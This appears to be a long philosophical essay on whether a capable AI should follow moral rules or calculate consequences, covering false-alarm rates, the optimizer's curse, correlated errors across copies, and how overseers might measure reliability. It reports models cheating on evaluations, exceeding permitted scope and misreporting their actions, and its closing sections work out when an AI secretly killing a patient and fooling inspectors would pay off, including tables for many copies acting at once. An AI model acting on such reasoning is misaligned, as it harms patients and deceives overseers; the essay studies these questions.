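Rules therefore do better when good exceptions are rare, when false alarms are frequent, or when a mistake does much more harm than a success does good. If each mistake does 1,000 units of harm, the agent breaks even at about one false alarm in 27,500 harmful cases. Getting better at finding the good exceptions hardly helps: if the original agent spotted all ten instead of nine, its break-even false-alarm rate would rise only from 3.6% to 4.0%.

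High stakes alone don't favor rules. If both the gain and the cost of a mistake were a thousand times larger, the break-even rate would still be 3.6%. If only the gain grows, the case for the rule eventually disappears. For example, if each good exception saved a net 110 lives, the agent would gain 990 lives in the nine cases it spotted, as many as it would lose by killing one person in each of the other 990 cases. If each exception saved more than that, the agent should act on its calculations, however often it wrongly calculates that it should kill.

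This is a problem for anyone who hopes the model will protect people from an AI that expects an enormous gain, as in the hedonium case. Following the rule does more good there only if such gains are correspondingly rare or if mistakes would also be enormous, as a mistaken decision to convert the galaxy to hedonium surely would be.

### Could a careful agent correct for its own mistakes?

The agent with a 10% false-alarm rate concludes 108 times that killing would do good, and it is right nine times, or once in twelve. The agent with a 1% rate is right about nine times in nineteen. That is less than half the time, but it is enough, because each success saves four lives and each mistake loses one, so an agent needs to be right only one time in five. Moore's advice never to break the rule is therefore good for the first agent but bad for the second. If each mistake lost 1,000 lives, an agent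 would need to be right 99.6% of the time, and Moore's advice would suit almost anyone.

A defender of calculation could reply that the agent with the 10% rate hasn't calculated properly, because it left out its own record. When it concludes that killing would save five people, it has a one in twelve chance of being right, so the expected value of killing is (1/12 × 4) − (11/12 × 1), or about −0.6 lives. An agent that accounted for this would keep the rule. More generally, an agent that knew its error rates and always corrected for them could not expect to do worse by calculating than by following the rule, apart from the time it spent calculating.

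This is right, so premise 2 doesn't rest on anything mysterious about rules. But people don't know their own error rates for decisions like this. Few have had the chance to compare their judgments that a killing would do good with what happened afterwards. The bias that affects the original judgment can also affect their estimates of their own reliability, since a person who badly wants to break a rule will easily believe that she has been unusually careful this time. A firm rule has the same effect as correcting for her likely error, without relying on her to make the correction.

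Suppose the agent with the 10% error rate checks each case twice and breaks the rule only if both checks favor it. If the checks err independently, the agent identifies 81% of the cases where breaking the rule would do more good, and its false-alarm rate falls to 1%. It saves 32.4 lives and loses 9.9, a net gain of 22.5 lives, compared with a net loss of 63 with a single check.

The checks have to be independent, though. If the agent in the hospital case mistakenly believes that the sixth patient's organs match, it will probably still believe this when it checks again. Real second opinions are only partly independent. People who share an interest in the result, or who got their facts from the same source, are likely to make the same mistake.

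So the model supports a high standard of evidence for breaking a rule, not an absolute rule for everyone. Some agents could never get evidence that meets this standard. That is probably true of most people deciding whether to kill someone for the greater good, but this is a judgment about people and doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

### The cost of thinking

Calculating takes the agents in the model no time. In *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents*, Agrawal and Danks consider an agent who needs time to think. Following a maxim such as "do no harm" has a value of 0. She considers it equally likely that overriding the maxim would gain 2*N* or lose 2*N*, and she can find out which by thinking for a while. She then overrides the maxim if she would gain, and otherwise follows it and gets 0. Thinking therefore gains her *N* on average, so she should do it if she loses less than *N* by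 taking the time, and otherwise apply the maxim at once.

They compare maxims to the principles of chess. A player can't examine every line of play, so she normally tries to control the center of the board, but she will give it up if she sees a forced checkmate in three moves. An agent who treats her maxims the same way will break one when she knows that breaking it would do more good, so she avoids the "rule worship" that critics often accuse rule-consequentialism of requiring.

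In the example, though, thinking always reveals the truth, so it can do harm only by taking time. An agent prone to false alarms can also do harm by acting on a wrong conclusion. The agent with the 1% false-alarm rate gains about 26 lives over 1,000 cases, or 0.026 lives per case, so it should consider breaking the rule only if the time spent thinking loses fewer lives than that. The agent with the 10% rate should not act on its conclusions even if thinking takes no time.

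Agrawal and Danks want agents to reconsider a maxim when a lot is at stake. You would normally tell a friend the truth if he asked where his weapon was, but if he has become ill and you think he will hurt someone, it is worth considering a lie. This seems sensible, partly because a mistaken lie would do little harm compared with the harm it might prevent, whereas mistakenly breaking a rule against killing would cause a death.

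People may also reconsider their rules for worse reasons. In the dictator game, an experiment in which one person decides how to split some money with another, people tend to give away a smaller share as the total grows. Agrawal and Danks expect this because a larger possible gain makes reconsidering the norm of fairness more worthwhile, though they don't claim that people are right to override it. Here the person who reconsiders the norm is also the one who gains, which is the situation Moore worried about.

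More thinking also reduces mistakes only slowly when the danger is rare. Agrawal and Danks use a version of Russian roulette with a five in six chance of a thrill worth 1 and a one in six chance of a death worth minus one billion. Suppose an agent imagines ten outcomes, drawn at these odds, and refuses only if at least one is a death. It will accept about 16% of the time, and would have to imagine 51 outcomes to bring this down to 0.01%. If the chance of death were one in a thousand, the gamble would still be terrible, but an agent that imagined ten outcomes would miss the danger 99% of the time.

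Agrawal and Danks take one remedy from Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, which is to imagine extreme outcomes more often than they really occur. They claim that a single imagined outcome would then almost always be enough. But by their formula, that outcome would be a death only half the time, so the agent would need to imagine about fourteen, which is still far fewer than 51. A strong aversion to a whole class of acts requires even less imagining, because an agent who has it rarely starts imagining outcomes.

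### Limits on any physical agent

Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, argues that a machine's ability to think much faster than a person would help it less than one might expect. Even a consequentialist with an oracle that instantly gives the value of any plan would still have to compare the plans. With four possible actions, each used at most once, there are 15 plans if order doesn't matter and 64 if it does. Ignoring order, each extra action roughly doubles the number. A machine that checked a billion plans a second would need 13 days for fifty actions and about 37 years for sixty. A machine a million times faster could handle only about twenty more actions in the same time.

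Real agents have no such oracle, so they must also predict what their acts will do. A common tool for this is a Bayesian network, which links causes to effects with probabilities. Calculating exact probabilities in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, and so is approximating them to a guaranteed accuracy. No known method solves every problem of this kind without taking impractically long as the problems grow, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Stenseke concludes that a perfect moral machine is impossible if they are right and no physical computer can escape the limit.

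He acknowledges that these results concern the hardest cases, and that small or well-structured problems may be easy. The larger problem for premise 2 is that an agent can do better than a rule without being perfect. Chess programs can't examine every line of play, yet they beat people who rely on good principles. In the model above, the agent compares only two options and needs only a false-alarm rate below 3.6%.

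Rules can be hard to compute too. Stenseke cites work by Lindner and colleagues, who found that a program can quickly check a plan against some duty-based principles, while checking it against utilitarianism is far harder. But principles about avoiding harm were also hard to check. An agent can often tell whether it is about to stab someone by looking at the act itself, but to tell whether it is about to cause harm, it has to predict consequences, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

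Stored rules save the most computation when the same situations recur. In *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, Stenseke and Balkenius simulated ten situations with possible actions valued between −40 and +40. One program tried every action and compared the results each time it had to choose. Another did this only once and stored the best action as a rule. Both reached the best values, but the program with rules used one-twentieth of the computing resources.

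This is roughly how Mill thought people arrived at their secondary principles. But the ten situations never changed, and the programs learned by trying every action, including the worst. Stenseke and Balkenius warn that real environments are far more complex. They recommend this kind of exploration only where no action would be devastating, so an agent couldn't acceptably learn a rule against killing that way.

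Some of Hooker's reasons therefore apply to any physical agent. It will have limited time and memory, it will lack some information about the world, and further thought will always use time and other resources. In hard enough cases it will sometimes be wrong. Self-serving bias need not apply, because a physical agent could lack interests of its own to favor, though it might have other biases. Haste affects some agents less than others, since a faster agent can do more thinking in the same emergency.

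None of this sets a minimum false-alarm rate anywhere near 3.6%. An agent with a rate of 0.1% would still face all the physical limits, but over the original 1,000 cases it would save about 35 more lives by calculating than by following the rule. The next section discusses how low an AI's rate could be.

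## Whether the case for rules survives in a more capable agent

### The archangel and the prole

The archangel in Hare's *Moral Thinking* never makes a mistake, so his false-alarm rate would be zero. *Philosophers*, an online guide to Hare's work, quotes his description of the archangel as having "superhuman powers of thought, superhuman knowledge, and no human weaknesses". In a new situation, the archangel sees at once what each alternative would lead to. He then forms a universal principle, perhaps a very specific one, that he could accept whichever person in the situation he turned out to be. He doesn't need intuitive principles and should think critically every time.

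The prole can't think critically at all, and he has the human weaknesses, including partiality, to an extreme degree. He should always act on intuitive principles. Since he can't work out which principles are good, he has to get them from someone who can.

Real people are somewhere in between, so Hare has them use both kinds of thinking.

An archangel running the hospital would withhold the antibiotic, because critical thinking with all the facts favors it. So if the AI is an archangel, two-level utilitarianism gives the sixth patient no protection. An actual AI will fall short of an archangel, and whether premise 2 is true depends on how far short it falls.

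### Corrupted hardware

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thinks that humans need moral prohibitions because of how they evolved. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (Yudkowsky 2008), he suggests that people evolved to do some things for reasons they sincerely believe are unselfish, and then to benefit themselves from the results. A revolutionary believes he is morally better than the corrupt rulers he wants to replace, but becomes corrupt himself once he takes power. He behaves this way, without planning to, because ancestors who did so left more descendants.

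If that is right, a person who thinks everyone would benefit if he seized power has little evidence that they would. Yudkowsky describes him as running on corrupted hardware. He can't detect the corruption by looking inward, because its results seem to him like facts about the world. The remedy is a rule that forbids cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when it *would* benefit the tribe. If the rule covered only cases where seizing power *seems* beneficial, he would say that in his case it really is.

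Yudkowsky then considers the case in which the only way to save five people from a train is to push someone else in front of it. A human might reply that he can't be in this situation, because his hardware doesn't let him be certain that pushing will save the five. The same person could add that in a society of AIs with no tendency to be corrupted by power, it would be right for an AI to kill the one person, and the other AIs would agree.

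Yudkowsky thinks this reply is a dodge, because people do have to make such choices. In any legal system, for instance, catching the guilty means imprisoning some innocent people. He still endorses "the end doesn't justify the means" for humans, but not for a society of AIs that make well-calibrated estimates, meaning that things they consider 90% likely happen about 90% of the time.

Yudkowsky also imagines minds with the opposite bias, which overestimate how much their own gains harm others. They would need a rule telling them to benefit themselves even when it seemed harmful. Without it, they would stop breathing for fear of using someone else's oxygen. On this view, a prohibition is useful because it corrects a particular bias, and an agent without the bias doesn't need it. He would expect a superintelligence to find some third option in the train case. But if there were only two options,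 and a well-designed AI judged it wiser to push, he wouldn't take that as a sign that something had gone wrong.

He adds that a single AI in a society of humans would have other things to consider, such as whether people would learn from its example. The AI would still decide by calculating consequences, with one more to include. The hospital AI is in roughly this position, but the proviso doesn't help the sixth patient much, since nobody will find out.

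### Corrupted programmers

One reader commented that corrupted humans would be programming these AIs, and doubted that anyone could check all of the code. Another replied that programmers might deliberately give an AI their mistaken ideas but would be unlikely to give it their corruptibility on purpose. They might still give it something similar by accident, and verifying that they hadn't would be a huge task.

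That kind of accident seems easier now than it did in 2008. Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of human writing and then, typically, on human ratings of its answers. The model could learn self-serving reasoning from either, and developers couldn't remove it by deleting a line of code. This doesn't show that such models will be corruptible in the way people are, since a model can reproduce what ambitious people write without sharing their motives. But Yudkowsky's argument that corruption by power would no more appear spontaneously in an AI than its transistors would bleed is less reassuring when the AI has learned from corruptible people.

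An AI could also favor itself without being selfish. Another commenter imagined an AI that believed it was humanity's only protection against hostile AIs, and suggested that this AI would be justified in killing a million or so people to protect itself. Someone replied that a superintelligence with no rivals could easily stay in power without killing millions. That may be true, but it doesn't apply to an AI that still has rivals. If such an AI overestimates how much everyone else depends on its survival, it will make mistakes much like a dictator's.

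Phil Goetz, another commenter, objected that Yudkowsky had traced the whole case for the prohibition to human fallibility and ignored how unpredictable outcomes are. The false-alarm model supports his objection, because it makes no difference in the model why an agent wrongly concludes that killing would do good. An unselfish agent with a 10% false-alarm rate needlessly kills as many people as a corrupt one with the same rate.

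### Capability and reliability

*Decision Procedures for Artificial Moral Agents*, a short paper for a 2023 workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, argues more generally that the right decision procedure for an agent depends on its capacities, so some artificial agents should decide differently from humans. The paper applies this to the paradox of hedonism, that people who aim directly at their own happiness tend to get less of it. Perhaps an AI could aim directly at a goal without this problem. Railton's tennis player had to stop thinking about winning in order to win, but a machine might play just as well whether or not it thought about winning.

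An indirect consequentialist can accept the general claim, since the best decision procedure for an agent is whichever one does the most good when that agent has it. But "capacities" could mean capability, which is how difficult a task the agent can complete, or reliability, which is how rarely it goes wrong across all the tasks it attempts. A surgeon who can perform an operation nobody else can, but who forgets to wash her hands one time in twenty, is very capable but not very reliable.

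Greater capability should help an agent spot more of the cases where breaking a rule would do good, but in the false-alarm model this made little difference.

Capability can also make each mistake more harmful, because people tend to give more power to agents that can do more. Suppose an AI has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the rate of the agent that gained about 26 lives by calculating, but each mistake kills 100 people instead of one. Over the same 1,000 cases it makes about 0.99 mistakes on average, so it saves 36 lives and loses 99, for a net loss of 63, the same as the agent with the 10% rate.

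More power, like higher stakes in general, strengthens the case for the rule only if it increases the harm from mistakes more than the good from successes. I expect this to be true of most rules against killing. A powerful AI could kill everyone by mistake, but it is hard to think of an equally large benefit that it could get only by killing people, though converting them to hedonium might be one.

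### The optimizer's curse

A more capable agent can also consider more options, and this can increase its false-alarm rate.

Suppose an agent estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Suppose also that its estimates are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average for any given option. The agent will still tend to choose an option it overestimated, because overestimating an option makes the agent more likely to choose it. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that an agent that takes its estimates at face value should therefore expect to be disappointed by its choice.

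Ben-Haim (2019) proves this in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* by comparing the chosen option with the one that is really best. The chosen option's estimated value is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. The agent must therefore overestimate the chosen option by at least as much as it overestimates the best one, which is zero on average.

The overestimate grows with the number of options. Smith and Winkler find that if the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. The formulas in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* give about 3.2 for 1,000 options.

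The curse is weaker when the options differ in true value. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler give figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. If neighboring options are one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates its choice's value by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. If they are three standard deviations apart, it picks the best one 98% of the time and the average overestimate falls to 0.07.

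Suppose the hospital AI considers a plan that would kill one patient and save nobody. The plan's true value is −1 life, and the AI's estimate has a standard deviation of half a life. The plan looks better than doing nothing only if the AI overestimates its value by more than two standard deviations, which happens about 2.3% of the time. That is below the break-even rate of 3.6%, so the AI could do more good by calculating.

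Suppose the AI is clever enough to think of ten such plans, all equally bad, and its errors in estimating them are independent. The chance that at least one looks worth doing is about 21%. With 1,000 plans it is practically certain. The AI estimates each plan as accurately as before, but it was previously reliable enough to break the rule and is now far too unreliable.

Better estimates can make up for this. If the standard deviation fell from half a life to a quarter, the AI could consider 1,000 bad plans and still have a false-alarm rate of about 3.1%. Doubling its accuracy would let it search 1,000 times as widely. But this assumes that the errors are normally distributed, which makes very large ones extremely rare. A badly mistaken assumption can produce a much larger error than usual, and an agent that searches widely is more likely to find a plan that depends on such an assumption.

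The errors may also be correlated. If the AI overestimates how well transplants work, every plan that involves one will look too good. Smith and Winkler point out that positively correlated errors reduce the curse, since they don't make one option look better than another. But the AI is also comparing these plans with following the rule, which involves no transplant, so the shared error makes all the plans look better relative to the rule.

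### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". Before looking at particular plans, the agent forms a prior, a view of how good plans of this kind tend to be. It then combines each estimate with the prior, giving noisier estimates less weight. For example, if the plans' true values vary about as much as the errors do, the agent should move each estimate halfway back toward the average for such plans. It can then choose the plan with the highest corrected estimate without expecting to be disappointed.

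Relying on a good prior is very close to following a rule. If plans to kill patients nearly always do harm, a good prior will make the AI doubt any calculation that favors one, much as one of Mill's secondary principles would. The main difference is that enough evidence can overcome a prior, and an act-consequentialist should want that if the evidence is good.

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* calls this solution "rather straightforward". The mathematics is straightforward, but Ben-Haim asks where the agent is supposed to get the probabilities. A company choosing between oil fields can use the results from earlier fields, but an AI deciding whether to kill someone for the greater good has few comparable cases. If it takes its prior from its own judgment, the prior may contain the same mistakes as the estimates.

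### One mistake in many copies

Human doctors make different mistakes because they differ in training, experience and temperament, whereas copies of the same AI model tend to make the same ones. If one copy wrongly concludes that it should let a patient die, other copies facing similar patients will probably reach the same conclusion.

Having every copy of an AI make the same mistakes doesn't by itself change the expected number of deaths. If 1,000 doctors each have a 10% chance of making a mistake, about 100 of them will make it. If 1,000 copies of an AI always agree and have a 10% chance of being wrong, either all of them make the mistake or none do. The average is 100 either way. But if only 100 doctors are wrong, the other 900 may notice and stop them, whereas nobody is in a position to do so if every copy is wrong. The difference also matters if 1,000 simultaneous mistakes would do more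 than ten times as much harm as 100, as they might if they caused the health system to collapse.

Copies are also poor at checking each other. Suppose three independent agents examine each of the 1,000 cases in the false-alarm model and break the rule only if at least two of them agree. If each agent has a false-alarm rate of 10% and spots 90% of the good exceptions, the majority has a false-alarm rate of 2.8% and spots 97.2% of the good exceptions. The three agents then save about 11 more lives than they would by following the rule. Three copies that always agree do no better than one, so they still save 63 fewer lives than they would by following the rule.

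Using models from different companies might help less than hoped. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers are now known. It finds that the errors of any two models have a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, and suggests several reasons, including overlapping training data and similar training on human feedback. It also finds signs that some of the answers were in the models' training data.

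I don't think this shows that the models reason in the same faulty way. Two forecasters who knew nothing and answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors on each question would be identical. Good forecasters who think independently will also be surprised by the same upsets. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues more generally that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares.

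Even so, the agreement could be bad for oversight. If several AIs approve a plan for the same mistaken reason, their agreement is weak evidence that the plan is good. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a related result by Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who found that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organization that uses it and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent evaluators would.

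### How reliable are current systems?

Current systems suggest that an AI can be capable without being reliable. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, over 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours if it discarded them (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. According to R&D World, METR also detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated.

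In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It was also less likely to give up before finishing a task. Such persistence is useful, but it makes it more dangerous for a model to misunderstand what it may do. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that in some tests the model did not accurately report what it had done.

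Tests of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, come closer to the false-alarm model. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra sometimes took actions it recognized were outside its permitted scope, for instance because it believed they were harmless. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected that the scenarios were simulated.

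None of this measures how often an AI would wrongly conclude that it should kill someone. The models weren't trying to maximize the good, and cheating on a test is very different from murder. But these systems are clearly not archangels, and the GPT-6.1 Astra case shows that a new model can be more capable than its predecessor but less reliable in an important way.

### Between the prole and the archangel

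Nearly every reason given so far for following rules depends on the agent making mistakes, having limited time or lacking information. None of these reasons would apply to an agent without those limitations, but not all of them get weaker as an agent approaches that point.

| Reason to follow rules | As the agent becomes more capable | If the agent is an archangel |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking takes time | Shrinks | Vanishes |
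| The agent lacks information | Shrinks | Vanishes |
| The agent is biased in its own favor | Probably shrinks, though it could learn bias from people | Vanishes |
| Searching many options finds overestimated ones | Grows unless accuracy or correction keeps up | Vanishes, since its estimates are exact |
| Each mistake does a lot of harm | Grows if the agent gets more power | Vanishes, since it makes no mistakes |
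| Copies make the same mistake | Grows with the number of copies | Vanishes, since it makes no mistakes |
| Other people need assurance | Depends on what they can know about the agent | May remain |

Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for the third row, and he is probably right that an ideal AI wouldn't need a rule against seizing power. But an AI that is much more capable than people and still makes some mistakes could need rules more than people do. A person who wrongly decides to kill for the greater good usually has one plan and a limited ability to carry it out, while an AI could choose the most promising of 1,000 plans and carry it out in every hospital at once.

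So premise 2 could become more plausible as AI improves and then fail. When it would fail depends on the false-alarm rate, which someone would have to measure.

### Finding out the false-alarm rate

Overseers could give an AI many cases in which breaking a rule would do harm and count how often it judges that it should break the rule. If it never does, a standard calculation gives an upper limit on its false-alarm rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 3.6%, they would need about 80 independent cases with no false alarms. If each mistake killed 1,000 people and each success still saved four, the break-even rate would be about 0.004%, and they would need about 82,000 such cases.

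Testing an AI on eighty cases sounds manageable, and 82,000 might be possible in simulation, but the cases would have to resemble the ones that matter, and nobody can test an AI by letting it kill people. An AI that recognizes a simulation may behave better or worse in it than it would in reality. Overseers could look at less serious decisions, such as whether it lies when it thinks a lie would help, but how careful an AI is about lying may not show how careful it is about killing.

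Overseers would also need to know which cases are harmful. This is harder when the AI knows more than they do, because it may be right when it proposes breaking a rule and they disagree. METR's difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol was similar in one respect, since the measurement changed enormously depending on whether certain results counted as successes or failures. Overseers can't learn whether an AI is reliable enough to make exceptions if they count every exception it proposes as a mistake, or if they accept its own account of them, because either approach decides the result in advance.

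Checking the facts behind a decision is more promising. In the hospital case, people could test whether the sixth patient's organs match before anyone withholds treatment. If the AI is often wrong about such facts, its false-alarm rate is probably high. If it is always right, they learn less, because it could still be wrong about things they can't check. They would also have to repeat the tests for each new model, because reliability can get worse from one to the next.

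Perhaps the AI could work out the rate for itself. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that an AI doesn't need mental tricks to compensate for known errors in its reasoning, because it can just correct them. This is a good reply for known errors, but another commenter asked what would happen if an AI had good reason to think that it was itself running on hostile hardware. It would then have to use that hardware to decide how far to trust it.

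Being unsure of its own reliability won't always lead an AI to follow the rule. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that its false-alarm rate is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 10%. If each mistake results in one death, the AI can still expect to save about 25 more lives over 1,000 cases by calculating than by following the rule.

The result is very different if each mistake kills 1,000 people and the gains stay the same. Suppose the AI is almost certain that it never has false alarms, but sees a small chance that its false-alarm rate is 10%. It should follow the rule unless that chance is below about one in 2,750. An AI would need very strong evidence to be that confident in its own judgment, and it is hard to see where it could get such evidence for cases that almost never happen.

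This gives considerable support to premise 2 for rules against grave harm, even in agents much more capable than humans. The support weakens if the expected gains grow along with the possible harm. An AI with good enough evidence of its own reliability should also, according to its own theory, go back to calculating consequences.

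## Trust, publicity and secret rule-breaking

An AI with good evidence of its own reliability could still have a reason to follow rules, because other people might not have that evidence. Ignorance, bias and the time it takes to calculate are reasons for rules that come from the agent's own limits. The remaining reason is how everyone else behaves when they can't be sure what the agent will do.

### The assurance argument

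Hooker imagines people who all try to calculate expected value and who all know this about each other. They also know that bias distorts such calculations. Each therefore expects the others to attack her, steal from her or break promises to her whenever they have convinced themselves that it would do more good. She would be wise to spend much of her time and money protecting herself. She would have little reason to believe what people told her, or to do her part of a bargain before the other person did theirs.

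Most of this harm doesn't depend on anyone breaking a rule. A patient who avoids hospital because he fears being killed for his organs may die of an infection, even if no hospital has ever done this.

Hooker's version relies on bias, but it also matters for an AI that has none, because patients can't inspect the AI's calculations. Suppose the hospital AI is an archangel. If someone asked why it had let a patient die, it would answer that this was for the best, and a badly biased AI would answer the same. Patients who can't tell the two apart will trust the archangel no more than they trust AIs of this kind in general.

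Proof that the AI never makes mistakes would not reassure every patient. Someone who didn't know what illness he would eventually have might welcome the hospital act, since he is five times as likely to be one of the five saved as to be the one sacrificed. But a man with a treatable infection already knows that he would be the one sacrificed. He has a reason to stay at home however well the AI calculates, because he fears that a correct calculation would lead it to sacrifice him.

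A rule that the AI treats everyone in its care deals with both problems. If patients know the rule, they can predict what the AI will do without checking its calculations or wondering whether their organs would do more good in other patients.

### Sidgwick's defence of secrecy

But nobody will find out about the hospital act, and patients can't lose trust over something they never hear about. In *The Methods of Ethics*, the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick accepted the implication that an act can be right if done in secret but wrong if done or recommended openly, an idea now known as esoteric morality. He also thought that it can be right to teach some people what it would be wrong to teach others, and that this doctrine should itself stay fairly secret.

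De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2013) give the fullest defence of Sidgwick in *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica*, the Polish version of a paper they published in English in 2010. One of their examples is a soldier who has deserted and faces a mandatory life sentence. He has two small children, and only one or two people the general trusts know what he did. If it became known that fathers could desert without punishment, the army would fight less well, so a public pardon would be wrong. The general instead gives him duties behind the lines, orders him to keep quiet and has the file destroyed, so the children keep their father and the army fights as well as before.

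De Lazari-Radek and Singer also discuss a case very close to the hospital act, in which a surgeon could kill a patient during a difficult brain operation and use his organs to save four others without anyone suspecting. They accept that this would be right if secrecy were perfect and if success didn't lead the surgeon to try it again in riskier cases. But real surgeons can't know in advance whether these conditions will hold, and telling them that they may kill one patient to save others would encourage their tendency to arrogance. So it is probably best to tell them, in private as well as in public, never to consider it.

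This is sensible advice for surgeons. It depends on their being fallible and easy to catch, though, and an AI might be neither.

Bernard Williams attacked Sidgwick's view as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. De Lazari-Radek and Singer say he had in mind white officials sitting in cane chairs and debating how best to govern the natives. The officials can consult each other and the imperial government, but not the people they govern, and they tend to persuade themselves that whatever serves the empire is best for everyone.

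De Lazari-Radek and Singer agree that this is a serious danger and count it among five reasons for consequentialists to be open in most cases. Societies also work better when people share a moral code and trust each other to follow it. Elites come to feel superior and find it easy to justify their own privileges. Adults have to teach morality to children, which they can hardly do in secret. Finally, most people don't want to be deceived, and on some theories of well-being, being deceived is bad for them even if they never discover it.

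Williams's objection applies to an AI that hides its exceptions to the rules, as long as the AI can make mistakes. Such an AI can't ask the sixth patient whether the blood sample was really his, or ask the doctors whether they know of another donor. Because it can't consult the people most likely to notice a false alarm, it should expect more false alarms.

Only the last of the five reasons would clearly apply to a perfect calculator that never got caught. Suppose a million people want their hospitals never to kill patients in secret, and a single secret killing is as bad for each of them as losing a hundred-thousandth of a life. The total harm to them is equivalent to losing ten lives, which outweighs the four that the hospital act saves. But these numbers are invented, and on a hedonistic view like Sidgwick's, frustrating a preference matters only if it affects someone's experience.

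### Must moral rules be public?

Many critics of Sidgwick think that moral rules must be public. In *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, Eggleston (2013) distinguishes three versions of this requirement. The weakest rules out any theory that could turn out to be wholly self-effacing, and a stronger version also rules out partly self-effacing theories. The strongest, from John Rawls, requires that it be good for everyone to accept a principle and to know that everyone else accepts it too.

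Parfit's Satan could probably make any theory fail the weakest version, so that version doesn't seem to count against consequentialism in particular. Sidgwick's view fails the other two outright.

Some philosophers defend the requirement as part of what "morality" means. Kurt Baier called esoteric morality a contradiction in terms. Eggleston cites Samuel Scheffler's reply that, if we define the word that way, the dispute is between consequentialist principles and moral ones, and we still have to decide which are better. De Lazari-Radek and Singer likewise say that a definition can't settle whether an act that does good only in secret is justified. This seems right, because an AI that learned that the hospital act wasn't "moral" in Baier's sense would still have to decide whether to do it.

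Hooker makes the requirement more specific in *Publicity in morality* (2010). He thinks moral rules must be suitable for people to acknowledge openly, teach to children, use in judging each other's behaviour and appeal to when they justify their own. In *Ideal Code, Real World*, he called the practice Sidgwick recommends "paternalistic duplicity" and said it would be wrong even if it maximized the good. He also considered a world with one genius and a million people who can understand only very simple rules. The genius could do more good with complicated rules of his own, but Hooker thinks he should follow the simple ones unless this would lead to disaster.

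De Lazari-Radek and Singer concentrate on that exception. Suppose the million are soldiers who can learn to stay at their posts until ordered to retreat, but who would run at the first sign of danger if they were allowed any exceptions. The genius correctly sees that resistance is futile, and he escapes. A television crew asks him why he left. If he explains that the rule has an exception for disasters, nobody will be able to teach the rule to the other soldiers, and the country will lose its only defence. He has to lie to prevent a disaster, so Hooker's theory requires the duplicity that Hooker wanted to rule out.

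This is a good reply to an absolute ban on secrecy. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also think the two theories differ little in practice, since Hooker allows that a single death can be a disaster. But the theories would still differ over the hospital act, because rule-consequentialists have good reason not to count organ shortages as disasters.

On Sidgwick's view, more acts become right for an agent as it gets better at keeping secrets, whereas on Hooker's view that skill is irrelevant. Hooker judges a rule by what would happen if people in general accepted it and knew about it. But he admits that morality as a shared code isn't a particularly consequentialist idea, so someone who believes only that results matter has no reason to accept it in cases where secrecy does more good.

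### How good the concealment has to be

An act-consequentialist can still consider the risk of discovery when deciding whether to break a rule secretly. Hooker points out that people who discover a violation typically respond with blame and distrust, and perhaps punishment. The damage is usually so great that even a low chance of getting caught can make the act's expected value negative.

Suppose the hospital act saves a net four lives, but if it became known, frightened patients would avoid hospitals and 10,000 of them would die. If the chance of discovery is *q*, the expected gain is 4 − 10,000*q* lives, which is positive when *q* is below 0.04%, or one in 2,500.

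A human surgeon could hardly be that confident, because he would have to fool his team, the family and perhaps a pathologist. An AI that kept the records, ran the pharmacy and knew what inspectors looked for might be able to fool them all.

The AI would also have to know that it could keep the secret. If it put the risk of exposure at 0.01% when the true figure was 0.1%, it would expect to save three lives but would actually lose six on average. To be 95% confident that the risk was below 0.04%, it would need to have kept about 7,500 comparable secrets without a failure, though an AI in charge of many hospitals might be able to practise on less serious ones.

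An act that would be wrong for one copy of the AI acting alone can be part of a highly beneficial pattern when many copies do it, even if discovery is almost certain. Suppose 10,000 copies each commit the hospital act, each with a 0.1% chance of discovery. The chance that at least one is discovered is over 99.99%. But together the copies save 40,000 lives, and if trust can collapse only once, they lose at most 10,000.

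The result depends on how the copies act and how people respond.

| Who acts, at a 0.1% risk each | Lives saved | Expected lives lost through distrust | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 4 | 10 | −6 |
| 10,000 copies at once, and trust collapses only once | 40,000 | About 10,000 | About +30,000 |
| 10,000 copies at once, and each discovery costs another 10,000 lives | 40,000 | 100,000 | −60,000 |
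| Up to 10,000 copies in turn, stopping at the first discovery | About 4,000 | About 10,000 | About −6,000 |

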